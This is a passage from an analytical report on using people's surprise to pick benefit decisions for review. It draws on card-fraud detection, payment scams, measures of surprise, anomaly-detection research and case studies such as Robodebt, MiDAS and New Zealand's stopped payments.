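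National statistics have the same gap. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts only confirmed cases in which someone lost money. It recorded 3.78 million cases of card fraud in 2025, 11% more than the year before, but the total loss hardly changed, at £594.9 million. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and smaller frauds are probably easier to overlook on a long statement.

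A bank could estimate how many frauds go unnoticed by asking cardholders about a random sample of undisputed payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to make these calls, because each call about an ordinary payment replaces one about a suspicious payment. Text messages would avoid that problem, though the bank would have to send many to find a few frauds. A benefits office that treats silence as agreement also misses errors that nobody reports, and it may miss more of them, since some people never appeal.

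### Who notices first

Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud*, asked 150 victims in the US what had first alerted them:

| First sign of the fraud | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A card or account statement showing a payment they didn't make | 75 | 50.0% |
| A notice from the bank or card issuer | 52 | 34.7% |
| A notice from another company | 6 | 4.0% |
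| Something else | 17 | 11.3% |

So half of the victims found a payment without being notified of it. One saw charges for pizza in an area where they didn't live. The bank's software might have flagged some of these payments a day later, so the survey can't show that the software would have missed them all.

Among victims who learned of the fraud from a notice, 69.8% found out within an hour of it happening, compared with 38.7% of those who learned from a statement. The real gap may be wider, because Alashwali and colleagues suspect that some people in the statement group counted from when they opened the statement rather than from when the fraud took place.

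This difference in speed doesn't show that software detects fraud faster than customers do. Most of the notices warned of a suspicious or fraudulent payment, but five victims had only received a notice of a withdrawal. A bank can send such a notice after every transaction, without suspecting anything. The customer then sees within seconds what she would otherwise learn from her statement, and her surprise at the payment can alert her to the fraud.

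The survey also overstates the share of fraud that cardholders find, because it covered only people who had lost money, even if they later got it back, and so left out fraud that banks blocked. UK banks stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance, or about £69 of every £100 that criminals attempted. The software let the other £31 through. If half of that first came to light on statements, cardholders would have found about £15 of every £100 attempted, not £50. This estimate is rough because it applies a survey of American victims to British fraud figures.

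Official US surveys suggest a similar effect. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 27% of people who had an existing account misused learned of it when a financial institution contacted them, while 21% noticed fraudulent charges and 10% noticed missing money. These figures exclude failed attempts. In 2014, when the Bureau of Justice Statistics still counted attempts, 45% of victims had heard from a financial institution and 18% had noticed charges. The bank's share was larger when the survey included attempts, as one would expect, but the questionnaire also changed in other ways. For instance, the 2021 figures include email and social media accounts, which banks don't monitor.

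None of these surveys asked how often cardholders fail to recognise payments they did make. Someone might forget a subscription, or not know the trading name of a café. This matters more for card fraud than for benefits, because fraud is so rare. Suppose that 240 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent and that cardholders notice 90% of those, or 216. The yield then depends on how many genuine payments they also question:

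| Genuine payments questioned | Total questioned | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 316 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,214 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,192 | 2% |

In the invented batch of benefit decisions, 10% of right decisions surprised people, and the last row uses the same share. At that rate, a bank would receive more disputes than it could handle. The arrangement can work only because people recognise nearly all of their own payments.

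### Text messages and declined payments

In newer systems, a bank can text the cardholder directly about payments with very high risk scores, without involving an investigator, as described in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. This is quicker and lets the bank ask far more people, but according to the handbook, careless use could damage customers' trust. Some customers want to be asked. When Alashwali and colleagues invited suggestions, 12 victims proposed alerts that would let them approve or decline a payment.

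Response rates look high, though the figures come from companies that sell fraud-alert services. Syniverse (2018) reports that customers of a large US bank responded to 80% of its fraud alerts, in a programme of more than two million messages. FICO's *FIS Award Shows How Communications Can Stop Card Fraud* also gives 80%, for a service that uses texts, emails and calls. Replies took 11 minutes when the payment was valid and 31 minutes when it was fraudulent. Rates were lower for a European card issuer in FICO's *After Hours*, where 66% of customers answered texts sent between 8pm and 8am, but only 50% answered during the day.

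The bank still has to decide what to do about customers who don't reply. It can treat silence as a no and hold the payment until it hears from them, which will leave some of them unable to pay for their shopping, or it can treat silence as a yes and let the payment through.

Declining a genuine payment is the opposite mistake from approving a fraud, and it surprises the cardholder at once. In 2017, about one consumer in 15 had a payment wrongly declined on suspicion of fraud, according to Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*. Visa's *Fraud and risk* cites a 2026 survey of merchants in which wrongly rejected payments were still increasing, even as fraud fell for the second year running. Datos Insights, a consultancy, estimates in *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) that false declines cost $213 billion worldwide in 2025, though a shop loses nothing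 if the customer pays another way.

Datos Insights observes that customers don't always call the bank after a declined payment and often just use a different card. If the payment was genuine, the bank may never learn that it made a wrong decision that surprised the customer. A text asking whether the payment was genuine, sent while the customer is still at the till, would give her an easy way to tell the bank.

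Criminals have learned to exploit these checks. Banks often send a one-time passcode to the customer's phone to confirm that she is making an online payment. UK Finance describes criminals who trick customers into revealing the code, then use it to buy something or add the card to a digital wallet. The bank mistakes the thief's use of the code for the customer's confirmation. A benefits office that texted claimants would need to protect its questions from similar fraud and convince people that the texts were genuine.

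### Payments the victim makes

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim sends the money herself because someone has deceived her about who will receive it or what it is for. If the bank asked whether she was making the payment, she would say yes. The bank then carries out the payment, as she expects.

These scams cost victims in the UK £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. Card fraud cost only slightly more, with about 15 times as many cases. Romance scams, in which a criminal pretends to be in a relationship with the victim, averaged 9.7 payments each. A victim who had to confirm each payment might have approved nine or ten of them. The early payments are often small, so the bank's software may not flag them either.

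The victim's surprise comes after the payment, sometimes years after. UK Finance records a scam when the bank has confirmed it, so part of the increase in 2025 probably comes from payments made in earlier years. An evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator counted scams by the date of the payment instead, so the two sets of figures can show different trends.

By then, reporting the scam may recover the money but can't prevent the payment. From October 2024 to March 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 438,300 refund claims from consumers, of which 301,500 qualified under its rules. Victims got back 88% of the money in the qualifying claims, or £316 million. Many people don't tell their bank even after discovering a scam. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 56% of 506 recent victims had told their bank, and 26% had reported the scam to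 nobody.

A bank can still use the payer's expectations if it gives her a fact to compare with them. Suppose a house buyer wants to send a deposit to her solicitor, but a criminal has emailed her the wrong account details. If the bank tells her that the name on the account doesn't match her solicitor's, she can be surprised before the money leaves. UK banks call this check confirmation of payee. The share of authorised losses caused by scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Not all of this fall is due to the check, since banks also ran public campaigns and criminals changed their methods.

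Checking the name on the account doesn't help someone who wants to pay an investment firm she doesn't know is fraudulent. The account belongs to the firm, as she expects, but she is wrong about what the firm will do with the money. UK Finance says that people who trust the recipient are likely to go ahead regardless of warnings. Losses from scams in which the victim pays the person she meant to pay rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

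Sometimes another person notices a scam that the victim doesn't. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters came into their bank to pay another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who arrested two people waiting outside in the company's van. The staff member was using a national scheme that trains branch workers to recognise such scams. The scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, about a tenth of the amount lost to authorised scams. When customers authorise the payment themselves, having a reviewer check large or odd transactions can do more than asking the customer.

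### Facts and awards

For card fraud, it works to ask the cardholder whether she made a particular payment. She can answer in seconds, without knowing anything about the bank's rules or its model. Some benefit decisions depend on the same kind of fact, such as whether a claimant works for a particular company or still lives in the UK.

Suppose the benefits office is about to stop 2,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly, and texts each claimant the fact behind the decision. If 80% reply, as the companies report for bank customers, the office will hear from 80 of the 100 claimants whose payments it would wrongly stop. If all 80 deny the fact, and so do a tenth of the others who reply, the office will have 232 cases to review and will find 80 errors. Reviewing 500 of the 2,000 cases at random would find about 25. This is a best case because it assumes that every error rests on a fact the claimant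 can check, and claimants may answer an unexpected text from a benefits office less readily than one from their bank. They also have less reason than bank customers to think that answering will help, since 84.5% of the victims who reported a fraud in the survey by Alashwali and colleagues got all their money back.

The amount of an award is harder to check. A claimant who receives $612 a month may not know whether she should be getting $580, because the answer depends on rules about rent, earnings and savings that she has never read. She can compare it with last month's payment, but if the office makes the same mistake every month, she will expect the wrong amount. She may find out only when the office asks for the money back, just as the victim of an investment scam may find out only when the money has gone.

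Asking her to confirm the facts behind the award, as Huang and Grote suggest for a refused mortgage, could catch false records but not a mistake in the calculation. She could truthfully confirm every fact and still receive the wrong award.

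## Can a system predict what will surprise someone? Evidence from anomaly detection

The woman with the namesake may lose her payment before she can report her surprise, so the office can catch her case earlier only by predicting that surprise. Researchers have worked out how to measure surprise and model what a person already believes. Researchers in anomaly detection, the search for unusual cases in data, have also learned what happens when software sends such cases to experts.

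### Measuring surprise

The simplest measure is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability *p* that a person gave to what then happened:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

The base-2 logarithm gives surprisal in bits. If a claimant thought an outcome 50% likely, its surprisal is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin landing heads. If she thought it 2% likely, its surprisal is about 5.6 bits, a little less than for six heads in a row. Ranking decisions by surprisal gives the same order as ranking them from least to most probable, so the logarithm doesn't affect which 500 an office reviews. The logarithm is convenient because the surprisals of independent events add up. If a letter contains two unrelated changes, each of which the claimant thought 25% likely, each has a surprisal of 2 bits and the letter has a surprisal of 4.

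The answer depends on whose probability goes into the formula. If an office expects nearly everyone with a full-time job to lose the benefit, its figure for the woman's stopped payment will be close to zero, while a claimant's estimate of a 2% chance gives 5.6 bits. Language models can't settle the matter either. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) reports that different models produce very different surprisals for the same text, and that larger models don't necessarily predict people's reading times better. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) asked models directly to score from 0 to 100 how much they expected something, with and without a piece of context. An office could ask a model the same question about a claimant's letter, but it would have to compare the scores with claimants' own answers before relying on them.

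Another measure, Bayesian surprise, is how far an outcome changes a person's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it by comparing the probability of each belief before and after the event:

Bayesian surprise = sum over all beliefs of (probability after × log₂(probability after / probability before))

Suppose a claimant thinks there is a 5% chance that the office has something wrong in her record. She thinks the office would stop her payment 21% of the time if her record were wrong and 1% of the time if it were right, so she puts the overall chance of a stop at 2%. When the payment stops, Bayes' rule raises her belief that the record is wrong from 5% to 52.5%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.525 × log₂(0.525 / 0.05) + 0.475 × log₂(0.475 / 0.95), or about 1.3 bits.

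The two measures can disagree sharply:

| What happens | Her earlier belief that the record is wrong | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her payment stops | 5% | 5.6 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Her name comes up in a random check of 2% of claimants | 5% | 5.6 bits | 0 bits |
| Her payment stops | 0.1% | 6.6 bits | 0.06 bits |

The random check is improbable, but she learns nothing about her record from it. Itti and Baldi argue for this reason against treating every outlier as surprising, since an event can be very unlikely under every explanation a person is considering. The last row is more worrying because a claimant who trusts the office almost completely will assume it had a good reason to stop her payment, so her beliefs hardly change. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes the same weakness in automated systems. As data accumulate, each new observation changes the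 system's beliefs less, and the measure can miss rare events that matter. Surprisal is therefore a safer basis for a trigger, even though Bayesian surprise is closer to what a reviewer wants to know.

Software can predict one kind of surprise without asking the person. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching clips of street scenes, television and video games, and used software to calculate the Bayesian surprise of each part of the picture. About 72% of eye movements went to places that were more surprising than average. When all four people who watched a clip looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. But the software had the same pictures as the viewers and modelled only their response to simple features such as colour and motion. To predict a claimant's surprise, a benefits office would also have to model what the claimant knows, which Itti and Baldi did not attempt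 for their viewers.

### Modelling what a person believes

In the 1990s, data-mining software found far more patterns than anyone wanted to read. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (1995), proposed that a pattern could interest a user because it was unexpected or because it was actionable, meaning she could do something useful about it. Their examples come from students' ratings of university courses. If only 8% of a class returns the rating form, when 60% to 90% usually do, the head of department will be surprised but can't change it. If a professor gets high ratings as always, the head won't be surprised but can use them to nominate the professor for a teaching award.

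The same distinction applies to benefit decisions. A claimant who didn't know that parliament had abolished a supplement will be surprised to lose it, but a reviewer can't give it back. The man who has already been wrongly refused three times expects the fourth wrongful refusal, which is actionable because a reviewer could overturn it. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin suspected that most unexpected patterns are also actionable, but didn't test this.

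They also separated hard beliefs, which no evidence would change, from soft beliefs, which a person holds to some degree. If more students return the form than are registered for the course, this contradicts a hard belief, so the data must be wrong. If a record shows that someone drove 250 miles in two hours on American freeways, this contradicts a soft belief, so the data may be wrong and somebody should check. For a claimant, "I have never worked for that company" is a hard belief, and "my payment should be about $600" is a soft one. An office could review contradictions of hard beliefs first, though people can be certain of something and still be wrong, for instance about whether they posted a form.

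An office will know only a few of a claimant's beliefs. De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, proposed a way to fill in the rest. He starts with what the person is known to expect. Many sets of probabilities will fit those expectations, so he chooses the one with the most entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the expectations allow. The surprisal of any outcome can then be calculated from those probabilities.

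Suppose a payment can stay the same, rise, fall or stop, and a claimant has said only that she is 90% sure it will stay the same. The method divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three outcomes, so a stopped payment gets a probability of 3.3% and a surprisal of 4.9 bits. If she also puts the chance of a stop at 1%, its surprisal rises to 6.6 bits, and a rise and a fall get 4.5% each.

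De Bie calls this choice the "safest bet" because any other would add assumptions without evidence. But the result depends on how the office lists the outcomes. If it splits "rise" into "small rise" and "large rise", the share for a stopped payment falls from 3.3% to 2.5%, although the claimant's beliefs haven't changed.

Bendimerad, Plantevit and colleagues (2019), in *Mining Subjectively Interesting Attributed Subgraphs*, applied the method to a map of places to eat, drink and study in London. They assumed that a user knew roughly how many places each area had and how common each type was across the city. The software looked for neighbourhoods that would surprise such a user, and found a strip around Hackney with a lot of food and nightlife but few colleges. Bendimerad and colleagues point out that these figures belong in the model only if the user knows or believes them. A claimant knows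 what she received last month but probably has no idea what share of payments the office stops in a year, so that share shouldn't go into a model of her beliefs, even if it helps predict what the office will do.

### Unusual cases and wrong decisions

A simpler approach ignores people's beliefs and looks for unusual decisions. A common method is the isolation forest. The software picks one feature at random, such as the number of children, and splits the cases into two groups at a random value. It splits each group again in the same way until every case is alone. The splits form a tree, and the software builds many trees, often 100. Unusual cases end up alone after few splits, so the software ranks cases by their average number of splits, fewest first.

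The household with seven foster children and a pension from abroad would be near the top of this list. If most families have one or two children, a single random cut between zero and seven is quite likely to separate this household from the others. The woman with the namesake would be much further down because her record looks ordinary, so a reviewer would get the foster household's correct award instead of her incorrect one.

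*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes an outlier, which has a low probability under some model, from an anomaly, which comes from a different process than normal data. Many outliers are noise, and others don't interest the people who check them. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a security system that flags servers with many logins outside office hours. When staff start working from home, these logins become ordinary, and the system raises many false alarms unless somebody adjusts it.

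Astronomers have the same trouble on a much larger scale. The SNAD project looks for rare objects in records of how the brightness of stars and galaxies changes over time. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAD* that 68% of the outliers in one of the project's earlier studies were bogus records. They add that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. A specialist in supernovae, which are exploding stars, may overlook a strange feature in a pulsating star that another specialist would notice immediately. Similarly, a reviewer who has never met the claimant may see nothing odd in a record that the claimant would reject at a glance.

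### Learning from the reviewer's answers

Analysts can improve such a list by labeling the cases at the top. In the method that Das, Wong and colleagues tested, every part of every tree starts with the same weight. The analyst marks the highest-ranked case as an anomaly or as ordinary. The software leaves the cuts unchanged but adjusts the weights so that cases like the confirmed anomalies move up and cases like the ordinary ones move down. It then shows the analyst the new top case.

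They tried this on eight datasets, including thyroid tests, mammograms and network attacks. The analyst answered 60 questions for the smaller datasets and 100 for the larger ones. The feedback never reduced the number of anomalies found, and sometimes doubled it. But the analyst was a computer program that always gave the right answer.

Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, measured what happens when human reviewers give some wrong answers. Using simulated data from car powertrains, they tried four ways of choosing which cases to ask about, with ten questions in each of five rounds over 28 days. The answers set the cutoff above which the software raised an alarm. Results were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fewer missed anomalies and fewer false alarms. Without any answers, the final score was 0.04. Asking about random cases raised it to 0.60, but only to 0.21 when 30%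 of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers did less harm when the questions were about the top-ranked cases, where the score was 0.51 with correct answers and 0.47 with 30% wrong. The scores varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little, but all four methods still beat the cutoff set without answers.

SNAD's experts work in a similar loop. In one project they inspected 2,100 outliers from about 26.5 million records and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, 57 of them previously unreported. That 5% yield is about what a benefits office would get by reviewing the invented batch at random, but it is still a good result because supernovae are much rarer than wrong benefit decisions. *Anomaly detection in Fink* (Pruzhinskaya, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that some of the same astronomers work on. It sends experts the ten most unusual objects each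 night, much as an office with a review budget would send its reviewers a fixed number of cases. In its first year it picked out 33 supernovae, 30 of them previously unreported.

A newer SNAD experiment tested how much it helps to tell the software what the experts want. Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2026), in *Supernova scores for active anomaly detection*, searched ten areas of sky and inspected 30 objects in each, 300 in all. Their software starts with an isolation forest, then discards trees that disagree with the expert's answers and grows new ones. In some runs they also gave it a few known supernovae, a score from a model trained to recognise supernovae, or both:

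| What the search used | Supernovae among 300 objects |
|---|---|
| Unusual features and the expert's answers | 7 |
| The same, with known examples | 14 |
| The same, with the supernova score | 4 |
| The same, with both | 45 |
| The supernova score alone, with no search for unusual objects | 44 |

Ranking objects by the supernova score alone did as well as the best version of the search. Semenikhin and colleagues reply that they aim to find much rarer objects, for which a good score may not exist. But a benefits office can collect as many examples as it can afford by asking claimants whether a decision surprised them. A model trained on those answers would probably predict surprise better than a general search for unusual records.

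### Choosing whom to ask

Each answer takes time, so the office has to decide what to use its questions for. Asking people its model is unsure about will improve the model. The office can also ask people at random to learn how often the model is right and when staff should ignore it. The first group's answers aren't a good guide to either, because the office chose those people for being hard to predict.

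*How to Allocate your Label Budget?* (Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis, 2023) tested this choice on 18 datasets. One strategy used all the answers to train the anomaly detector. Another used them all to decide when the detector should decline to judge a case, a form of the reject option that Chow studied. The paper's proposed strategy divided the answers into 15 rounds and gave each round to whichever use had recently changed the detector's results more. The penalty was 1 for a missed anomaly or a false alarm, and much less for declining to judge. The proposed strategy's average penalty per case was 0.043, about 20% lower than the 0.055 and 0.054 of the other two.

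The mixed strategy was not always best. On five datasets, where the detector was already accurate, putting everything into training did about as well or better. On three others, the detector was only slightly better than chance and didn't improve with the answers, so it was best to work out when to ignore it. Nobody knows yet which of these cases a predictor of claimants' surprise would resemble. An office should therefore start by asking some randomly chosen people what they had expected, and these could be the same people whose cases it picks for a random audit.

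### Doctors and unusual X-rays

A flag is useful only if the reviewer uses it. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed eight doctors 26 chest X-rays with suggestions from a mock-up of an AI system that looks for pneumonia. Some of the X-rays looked like children's, which can be a problem for a model trained on adults, and an alert flagged these as unusual inputs. Other alerts flagged very high or low confidence, or an explanation that highlighted an area outside the lungs.

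All four doctors who weren't radiologists wanted the alerts about unusual input, but only one of the four radiologists did. One doctor called such an alert "more of a nuisance than anything". Radensky and colleagues suggest that the non-radiologists relied more on the AI, so they gained more from knowing when it was unreliable. In a second study, 33 radiologists used a version with alerts for high and low confidence but not for unusual input, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They had little room to improve, since on average they judged seven of the eight relevant X-rays correctly before they saw the AI's suggestion.

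These doctors used the system, as reviewers in a benefits office would, and nobody asked the patients what they had expected. Marking a file "unusual" may likewise not help a benefits reviewer who is already going to check it. The prediction is more useful for deciding which files she opens.

### Predicting one claimant's surprise

An office could predict what a claimant expects from what she already knows. It could start with her last award, as a bank starts with a cardholder's usual spending, and adjust it for changes she has reported, such as a new baby or a higher rent, and for changes the office has told her about. To turn the gap between this figure and the actual decision into a probability that she will be surprised, the office could use what people in similar circumstances had said they expected.

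A model could easily estimate the woman's surprise from the wrong information about similar people. Suppose that 95% of claimants whose records show a new full-time job lose the benefit. She doesn't know about the payroll entry, but if the model uses that 95% as her own expectation, it gives her stopped payment a surprisal of 0.07 bits and puts her near the bottom of the list. If the model uses only her last award and the changes she reported, and 98% of people in that position expected their payment to continue, the surprisal is 5.6 bits.

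Leaving out the payroll entry also means that a man who really has started a job, but hasn't told the office, gets the same 5.6 bits as the woman, although he may have spent weeks expecting the payment to stop. The model can't distinguish them because the office has the same information about both.

A model that predicts surprise well on average will still be wrong about some people. A fruit picker may expect his benefit to change every summer, but a model based on last month's award will flag the change each year. When parliament abolishes a supplement, a survey may show that most claimants knew about it. A model based on that survey will predict that a claimant who spent that year in hospital isn't surprised, though she may not have known.

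These mistakes could reduce the number of errors that reviewers find. In the invented batch, 240 wrong decisions and 960 right ones surprised people. Reviewing 500 of these at random would find 100 errors, compared with 20 if the 500 were chosen at random from the whole batch. Suppose instead that a model flags 1,200 decisions, and 60% of the people concerned really are surprised. If the model predicts surprise equally well for right and wrong decisions, about 153 of the flagged decisions are wrong, and reviewing 500 of them at random would find about 64 errors.

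Now suppose that false records cause the model to flag only 30% of the people surprised by a wrong decision. It flags more of the people surprised by a right decision than before, so its overall accuracy at predicting surprise is unchanged. The 500 reviews now find about 34 errors. An office testing such a model should therefore use cases that staff have decided again to check how well it predicts surprise among people whose decisions were wrong.

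## Would it have caught the large failures in benefits administration?

The woman with the namesake lost her payment because of one false entry in a record, but in the worst known failures in benefits administration, a single rule produced thousands of errors. Four of these failures are documented well enough to ask what the affected people expected, which of the three triggers would have flagged the errors, and whether that would have happened before anyone lost money.

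### Robodebt

In 2016, Australia's welfare agency began using software on a large scale to find people who had earned more than they reported while on a benefit. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Claimants had reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. If the two didn't match, the agency wrote to the claimant and asked her to explain. If she didn't reply, or had no payslips to send, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

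Suppose a student works full-time for half a year at A$2,000 a fortnight, earning A$26,000, then studies on a benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports that she earns nothing while she studies. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit. The tax figure, the arithmetic and her reports are all correct, and the only mistake is the assumption that she earned the same amount all year.

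When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

A student who had reported her income correctly would not have expected a debt. But her surprise did not trigger a review, because the agency wanted payslips, which could be several years old. Staff also had far too many cases to check, because the software raised the number opened from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. If staff could still check 20,000 a year properly, they would have seen about 385 of each week's cases, or 2%.

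### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake from 2013 to 2015 with a system called MiDAS. According to a federal appeals court in 2019, the software spread a claimant's earnings over a whole quarter and compared the result with what she had reported each week. If the figures differed, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to her online account. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

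Many of these people had found work and no longer had a reason to log in. Some first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refunds, so their surprise came too late to prevent the loss.

Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 fraud findings and found no fraud in 93% of them.

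With an error rate that high, the choice of trigger hardly matters. If someone had drawn three of these files at random, the chance of finding at least one error would have been over 99.9%. A small random audit in the first month would have exposed the problem without any measure of surprise, provided that the auditor looked for evidence of fraud and didn't just repeat the software's calculation. Many findings were wrong even when staff were involved. Staff had played some part in finding fraud in another 22,589 cases, and the agency later judged about 44% of those findings to be wrong.

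### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing and eating. Until 2016, nurses used their judgment to decide how many hours each person needed. The state then handed the decision to an algorithm, which sorted people into groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, The Verge reported in 2018.

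This case suits predicted surprise best. Cerebral palsy is lifelong, so someone who received 56 hours last year and whose health hasn't improved will expect about 56 again. A comparison with last year's hours, like a laboratory's delta check, could have flagged the 43% cut as soon as the assessor entered the answers, without waiting for Dobbs to complain.

But a flag would have helped only if the reviewer could question the method. Lawsuits revealed that the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, and a careful reviewer might have found those errors. Other cuts came from the algorithm working as designed, and a reviewer who only re-entered the answers would have confirmed them.

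In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm because the state's public notice had not properly told people that the algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. This reasoning is close to the argument that people need to be able to plan. The court concluded that the state had probably changed the rules without fair notice, which did not require deciding how many hours of care anyone needed.

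### New Zealand's stopped payments

Since March 2026, a New Zealand law has required annual checks on about 330,000 people who receive certain payments. The checks were meant partly to find out who had boarders, whose rent can reduce a housing subsidy. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) set out in advance which steps software would take:

| What the person does | What happens |
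|---|---|
| Confirms that nothing has changed | Software usually continues the payment |
| Doesn't provide the information | Software stops the payment on the due date |
| Reports a change | A staff member deals with it |

Two separate failures followed. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) gives these figures:

| Cause and payment | People affected | Money owed to them |
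|---|---|---|
| Gap in the law: Winter Energy Payment | 16,270 | At most NZ$301 for an individual |
| Backlog: main benefits | 2,460 | NZ$390 on average |
| Backlog: supplementary payments | 11,990 | NZ$140 on average |

The Winter Energy Payment helps with heating costs. The government never meant the checks to affect this payment for pensioners and veterans, but nobody wrote that exception into the law. If a pensioner didn't return the form about her disability allowance in time, the software could stop her winter payment too.

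The backlog hurt people who had returned their forms. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that the ministry had expected most online replies to need little or no staff work. Only about 46% of replies came online, and about 80% of all replies needed a staff member, compared with the third that the ministry had planned for. Staff fell behind, and the software stopped payments on the due dates while completed forms were still waiting. The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a union statement, says that 14,450 people lost benefits this way. The true number is lower because that figure adds together two backlog groups that overlap, as Waatea News points out.

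Automation made both failures worse, but it was not the original cause of either. Staff stopping payments by hand would have faced the same gap in the law, although one of them might have hesitated before stopping a pensioner's heating money in winter. The backlog came from a bad forecast and too few staff. It cost people money because the ministry had set the software to stop payments, rather than continue them, when a check wasn't finished.

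One purely technical fault followed a software update, when the ministry's system failed to send emails telling people they had new mail in their online accounts. The ministry gives no separate count of the people this affected. The system did send other automatic emails warning people that their payments would stop. According to the review, as quoted by the Public Service Association, these emails led more people to contact the ministry when staff were already struggling.

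People who had returned their forms expected their payments to continue. The Labour Party's *Luxon must step in on bungled benefits* (2026), an opposition press release, describes an 84-year-old man who lost his winter payment and disability allowance although he had done everything right. The ministry had already written in January 2025 that most pensioners with a disability allowance or housing supplement had never had it checked, and that a compulsory check might confuse them.

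### What each trigger would have flagged

All four systems relied on fixed rules, so a confidence-based trigger would have had nothing to act on. The other triggers could have flagged many of the errors, though not always in time:

| Failure | Impact-based trigger | Predicted surprise | When people could report surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Large debts | Nearly all debts | After the first letter, if they saw it |
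| MiDAS | All findings of fraud | Nearly all findings of fraud | For some, after losing money |
| Arkansas | Large cuts in hours | Large cuts with no improvement in health | When they learned their new hours |
| New Zealand, winter payment | Few cases, because the sums were small | Stopped payments with no reported change | Within days of the first missed payment |
| New Zealand, backlog | Stopped main benefits | Payments stopped after a form had arrived | Often after the payment stopped |

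An impact-based trigger would have done well in Michigan and Arkansas, where the decisions were serious. In New Zealand, it would have ranked stopped main benefits first and winter payments near the bottom, so it would have reached the largest group of errors slowly. It would also have needed more time from the staff who were behind with the forms.

Predicted surprise looks impressive in the table partly because it flags so many decisions. In Robodebt, a model of surprise would have had trouble distinguishing debts for income people had correctly reported years ago from debts for income they forgot to report, because hardly anyone expects either. In Arkansas, the previous year's hours and an unchanged diagnosis would have given the model more information.

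In New Zealand, the software could have caught the backlog errors even more simply, by checking, before it stopped a payment, whether the person's form had already arrived. This check doesn't require a model of what anyone expects, but the ministry would first have had to record each form when it arrived. In a reply to an information request, the Ministry of Social Development (2025) said it had no tracking system to confirm whether forms had come back. It also couldn't say how many people had lost payments and had them restored after staff found the forms, because that would have meant opening individual files. A year later, the ministry had to go through 51,000 files to find the people the backlog had affected.

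### When no reply counts as agreement

In Robodebt, MiDAS and New Zealand's annual checks, people who didn't reply could lose money. Someone who never saw the letter will be very surprised when her payment stops, but in the office's records she appears to have nothing to say. Someone who expected the decision and wrote back to dispute it looks more like a person with a problem, even though he was less surprised.

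Suppose an office writes to 1,000 people about income that doesn't match its records, and 300 of them never see the letter. If staff review a case only when the person replies that they are surprised, they will review none of those 300. If the office also treats silence as agreement, it will decide all 300 cases against the claimant, and no human will check those decisions for errors.

The office may even have caused the person's silence, as New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development did for some people when its email alerts failed. The ministry's *Appendix 1*, which sets out the design of the checks, allowed staff to give a person up to 20 more working days or excuse her from that year's check, but only if she contacted the ministry first. She was unlikely to do that if she didn't know about the check.

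The UK uses a similar design for some checks on Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age. According to Homeless Link, a charity, claimants must confirm or correct a summary of their details in their online accounts. If they don't, the government may suspend their payments and close their claims. It sends the request by text and email as well as to the account, and then sends reminders, so fewer people should miss it.

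An office could treat silence as missing information instead. Before stopping payments to people who haven't replied, it could phone some of them, and pause the process if many never saw the letter.

### When one fault surprises thousands

Suppose a faulty rule turns 2,000 of the right decisions in the invented batch into wrong ones. If 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones still surprise people, the numbers become:

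| Decisions | Normal batch | Batch with the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 2,400 |
| Surprising and wrong | 240 | 1,440 |
| Surprising and right | 960 | 760 |
| Errors found in 500 reviews | 100 | 327 |
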